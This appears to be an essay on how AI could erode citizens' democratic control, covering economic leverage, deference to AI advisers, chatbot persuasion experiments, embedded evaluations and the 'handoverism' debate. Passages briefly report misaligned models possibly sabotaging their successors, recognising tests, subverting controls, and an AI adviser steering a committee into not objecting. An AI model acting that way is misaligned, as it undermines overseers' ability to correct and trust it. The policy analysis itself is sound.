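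Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar process the "intelligence curse". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* summarises their essays as arguing that owners of capital could copy superhuman labour instead of hiring people, and that powerful actors would then lose their incentive to invest in people.

Suppose taxes on wages bring in 80% of a government's revenue. If a quarter of workers strike, the government loses 20% of its revenue. If AI does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 10%, the same strike costs the government 2.5%. The strike would also close fewer hospitals and ports.

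Oil states are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their people. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. But Saudi Arabia may be the more useful warning, because people there can live comfortably without being able to vote out their rulers. Norway also has a great deal of oil but is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Similarly, the paper recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

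*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. This partly assumes the point in dispute, that votes will still count when voters have nothing else to bargain with. Pensioners are some evidence that votes can still count in that situation. They do little paid work and could hardly hurt a government by striking, yet politicians court them because they vote. But workers who expect to retire one day have reason to support pensioners, and a whole population without work would have no such allies.

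Another weakness is that these scenarios rely on uninterrupted AI progress, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds in all the accounts of gradual disempowerment it discusses. People who are losing their influence may well interrupt that progress. American voters still had considerable leverage in November 2026, when they changed control of Congress and blocked dozens of data centres.

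A government that no longer needs its citizens has a motive to ignore elections, but it still needs someone to enforce its decisions. Keeping people in the army and police may therefore protect democracy more than keeping them in offices. Even a requirement to keep people in those roles would be controversial. In February, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. Publicly owned shares in AI companies would also give citizens leverage, since the income would not depend on anyone's work, but a later government could sell the shares or change the law.

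### Approving whatever the AI advises

Citizens can have a binding vote and plenty of time, and still do no more than approve an AI system's recommendation. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they let AI systems reach a position to do them great harm. They hand off decisions when they let AI decide, which includes cases where a person is formally "in the loop" but in practice does whatever the AI recommends.

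The draft gives an example from *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. A human committee is in charge of an army of AI systems, which negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart. Nobody on the committee objects. Whenever members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree.

Members who defer to an AI adviser may be behaving sensibly. Suppose the adviser is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the members on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the adviser will be right in 89% of those disagreements. Members who notice this will stop objecting. Nobody will then catch the adviser's mistakes on the other 5% of questions, or notice if those mistakes tend to favour the company that built it.

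Similarly, Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his worry that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

People already depend on experts whose work they can't check. A reader of the AI Futures Project's draft pointed out that shareholders spend little time overseeing most companies, although the employees could destroy a company if they all acted together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. Its test is whether people can still shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements through suitable institutions. The comparison with employees is only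 partly reassuring, because employees rarely all share the same goals, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model might.

Organisers can do a good deal about dependence:

- They can ask the AI only about facts and leave questions of value to the members.
- They can ask members to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, and consult systems from competing companies.
- They can occasionally slip in a recommendation with a deliberate flaw, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If members approve it, the oversight isn't working.

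The AI Futures Project also expects powerful actors to trust AI too early but hand decisions over to it too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly gets in the way. This is a fair concern in a hospital, where patients can die waiting for approval. It is less persuasive for decisions about AI's limits, where the purpose of requiring approval may be to slow things down.

### Persuasion by chatbot

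*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant in the main groups talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

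The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by 11.8 points. The researchers also measured what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it wrote | +3.6 |
| Training a small open model to pick its most persuasive replies | About +3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
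| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The extra training made the small open model, which anyone can run cheaply, at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The few companies that can build frontier AI are therefore unlikely to remain the only ones with AI this persuasive. Rules against targeting people with their personal data would also leave most of the problem in place, because personalisation added so little to the models' persuasiveness.

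These numbers do not mean that a chatbot can swing 12% of votes, because someone who moves from 30 to 42 on the scale still disagrees. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4. Participants were also paid to start the conversation and heard only one side. In a real campaign, many people would close the window, and the other side would have chatbots too. But the newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and current ones may well be more persuasive.

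The most worrying result for citizens' assemblies is that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which is also what a good briefing does. When instructed to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, that is about one claim every 20 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check.

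An assembly has better defences than a voter alone with a chatbot, because members hear opposing witnesses and staff can check claims between weekends. But its small size is a weakness. The proposal on protecting jobs in Snohomish County failed by one vote out of 29, so a lobbyist could have changed the result by persuading just one more member.

### Petitions and invented supporters

AI can also interfere before anyone votes. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, studies ballot initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to force a public vote. He thinks they can work as "safety valves" for discontent. AI makes initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, finding likely supporters and writing messages for each of them. He fears "automated plebiscites", votes held without the public discussion that should precede them.

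He argues mostly through a scenario set in 2029, in which an AI system with secret backers finds widespread anxiety about immigration in a European country, drafts an initiative for mass deportation and organises the signatures within days. Thousands of invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for it online, and the initiative passes with 58% of the vote.

His real-world examples are weaker. A fake recording of a candidate discussing vote-rigging circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but he says only that it potentially swayed the result. He also sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum, which took place years before AI could write convincing messages. Personalisation had a small effect in the British experiments, so cheap drafting and invented supporters are more plausible dangers than the highly personalised persuasion he fears.

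They matter for AI because petitions are one of the few ways residents have set the agenda themselves, as in the votes on data centres. A developer could use the same tools to get a measure that favours it onto the ballot, or to make a town's opposition look smaller than it is. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that AI can shape what citizens see and believe before public institutions notice a new narrative.

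Lower costs can help groups with little money, since a tenants' group without a lawyer could now write a decent initiative. Raising the number of signatures required would hurt such groups more than rich ones. A better rule would require signatures from verified residents and disclosure of who paid for the campaign. David Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits of algorithms, and AI platforms that serve the public interest. Sortition protects better against invented people, because an organiser who writes to real addresses and meets the members in person will not seat a bot. Members could still read posts by thousands of bots outside the meetings.

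### Deciding too late

AI companies report different rates of progress. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

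None of these figures directly measures how soon AI will become dangerous, but it is useful to compare them with the pace of public processes. Snohomish County took 11 months over its assembly. If OpenAI's home city had approved an assembly on research agents in March and taken as long, it would have been less than two-thirds complete in October, by which time the agents' success rate had doubled.

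Companies can also give citizens time to deliberate. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A standing assembly whose members already knew the subject could meet on two weekends in those 14 days. But Anthropic chose the waiting period itself and can shorten it.

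Limits that citizens set in advance work however fast AI develops, as long as someone can tell when a company has reached one. If a company may continue until an assembly objects, it benefits from every week of delay. But if it must stop at a threshold until the assembly approves, delay costs it money, which gives it a reason to answer the members' questions quickly. Stopping also delays useful models, including ones that might help to find new medicines. Citizens would have to decide whether that is acceptable when they set the threshold.

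Standing bodies help in a different way, by removing most of the preparation. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries working in parallel, for example on safety, the economy and rights, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. If each subject needs six days, one jury would take 18 days to cover three subjects, while three juries could finish in six days plus the time to reconcile their conclusions. Adding more juries would not shorten the six days each subject needs.

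Slowing AI down would do more than either. In July, six writers including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Citizens could complete an 11-month process only once in a year, with no time to reconsider their decision, but over a decade they could reconsider it about ten times.

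The slowness of legislatures can also become an excuse for leaving them out. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion in February that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, though he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". In September he said that joint oversight by democratic governments "would be the work of years", although he had written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Legislatures are slow, but if oversight takes years to build and powerful AI may arrive within one, that is a reason to start building oversight at once or to delay the AI.

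### What companies don't show

Citizens can't set sensible limits for models they have never heard of. In November, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some increasingly capable internal models could safely be released at all. Castro writes that the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions.

Testing a model just before its release does not solve this. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. While only employees are using it, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage its successor. Much of a model's safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers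 every use of the model. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does the kind of embedded work it recommends, but the argument does not depend on who carries out the tests.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the embedded evaluations that companies promised in September may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. It recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove each of a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This format would also suit a citizens' assembly, because members who could not follow a technical evaluation could still ask which claims had failed.

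The first results are mixed. On 16 November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and this part of the arrangement seems to have worked, since the public learned of the dispute within three weeks.

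An assembly would need to know at least four things, none of which requires publishing a dangerous method.

| What citizens would need to know | Why | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| How far the strongest internal model is ahead of the public ones | Otherwise they set limits for an outdated model | Its design and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) |
| What the company uses it for, including how much of the work on the next model it does | Some dangers arise before release | The research itself |
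| What has gone wrong, and how the company responded | It shows whether the controls work | Techniques that an attacker could copy |
| What evaluators asked for and did not get | It shows how far to trust a reassuring report | The contents of the documents |

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to improve the security of the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without any safeguards. But a thief gains little from knowing that a much stronger model exists, and citizens need to know this more than anything else in the table.

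### The dispute over "handoverism"

Citizens could lose their influence in all these ways without anyone intending it. But some people in the AI industry think humanity should give up control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with their interests. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

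It is unclear how many people believe this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared, so this is probably more of an impression than a measurement. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, speaks of a "silent consensus" in the industry. In a lecture at Harvard, he said it exists because people feel that control by AI is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects the consensus, and he published the lecture on OpenAI's website as his own view (Ball, 2026, *The Silent Consensus*).

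The dispute became public on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Its supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it is logical for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison works for tasks with an agreed goal, such as reaching a destination the passenger has chosen, but politics is largely an argument about which goals to pursue.

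Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Williams was not convinced by Amodei's response, and considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

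Amodei's distinction is useful, but it would not prevent a gradual handover. A health service could give AI one task after another, such as designing drugs, then choosing which ones to test, and then deciding which patients get them first, which is a political decision.

### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei's denial matches his earlier public statements but thinks that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a plan. To Mowshowitz, the proposed alternatives all seem either worse than handover or too unstable to last, and the only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He thinks AI leaders know that the public does not want a handover, and that they speak of "doing something democratic" and hope someone will work out the details later.

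The instability comes largely from competition. A company that lets AI make its decisions will usually move faster than a rival that waits for human approval, so the rival has to copy it or fall behind. Countries face the same pressure. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. The proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

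This is a serious challenge to anyone who expects citizens to supervise superintelligence. But it rests on the absence of a good plan, and people have been working on such plans for only a short time. A ban on building superintelligence might not hold either, because the same competition would tempt countries to cheat. Still, a ban may be easier to check than the quality of human control over an existing system, and citizens could choose it while they still have leverage.

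Lovely thinks any legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology, whereas companies ask only how people would adjust it. Some legislators agree that the question belongs in politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are promoting a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

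### AI for everyone or a government in charge

Some people hope to avoid both a ban and a handover by spreading AI's power widely. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, points out that "democratising" artificial superintelligence (ASI) can mean either giving everyone their own AI or making a single powerful AI answer to a democratic government or a public vote. Dickens is wary of the second because it could force everyone to live as the majority wants. If one system is strong enough to overrule everybody, people have civil liberties only as long as its controllers allow them.

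Giving everyone a superintelligent AI at once would not work either, since whoever built it first could simply keep it. Dickens therefore outlines a gradual plan:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better one, which must not be strong enough to defeat all the existing ones combined.
3. Give everyone the better one, and repeat.

Suppose all the personal assistants together have a strength of 100 and the developer's new model has 60. If the developer keeps the model to itself and tries to seize power, it will lose. If the model has 150, the developer might win. The plan therefore depends on each new model being only a small improvement on the last, and a burst of self-improvement in one laboratory would make it fail.

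Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of overcoming the problem of a developer who keeps the AI. The plan probably doesn't help at all if attacking is easier than defending, because one person with a superintelligence could then do catastrophic damage. It also wouldn't protect animals, which can't have assistants. It would need a binding treaty, monitoring of AI chips and a way for the other parties to shut down AI development if one party broke the rules. Dickens concludes that a pause would be safer and apparently no harder to achieve.

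Each arrangement fails to protect citizens' authority in a different way. Personal AIs protect individuals but leave nobody to decide on limits that must apply to all of them. A government AI can enforce common limits, but citizens need a way to stop the government if it misuses the system. Dividing control among several bodies, each able to halt the system, would be safer than relying on one elected leader, but these checks would also make it slower than a rival without them.

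### The companies' answers

Other AI executives reject handover too. Sam Altman called it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be "okay" with it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" for commercial advantage without changing what they build. His criticism has some merit, since all these companies sell AI that does more and more work without people.

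OpenAI has since made a more specific proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: AI companies would agree on shared limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold.

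OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The score is easy to compute, and easy to compare if everyone uses the same text. But it doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running or what tools they have, and a swarm carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone can't measure how far AI exceeds people at other tasks.

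The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that can be raised still restricts companies until it is raised. OpenAI also says that it paused work on its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position. Without a numerical limit or an inspector, though, outsiders can't tell whether a company is complying.

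OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which leaves one opening for citizens. If the company means this, it could ask an independent assembly to set the first threshold, and it could promise to stop there until the assembly agreed to raise it. That would put the decision at Level 3 or 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, well above anything the companies have tried.

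### Which of the four tests each threat attacks

| Threat | Test | How citizens' input would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of leverage | Effect | Governments can ignore the result at little cost |
| Dependence on AI advice | Information | Citizens get conclusions they can't check |
| Persuasion | Information | Misleading claims arrive faster than anyone can correct them |
| Fake participation | Agenda | Invented supporters help decide which questions come up |
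| Speed | Effect and revision | The decision comes after companies have acted, and the next chance comes later still |
| Secrecy | Agenda and information | Nobody can raise a question about a model they don't know exists |
| Deliberate handover | All four, and revision for good | People can't take back control from a system stronger than they are |

Revision is the most important of the four to protect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. An assembly that followed bad advice this year can correct itself next year if it can still meet, call witnesses and stop a running system.
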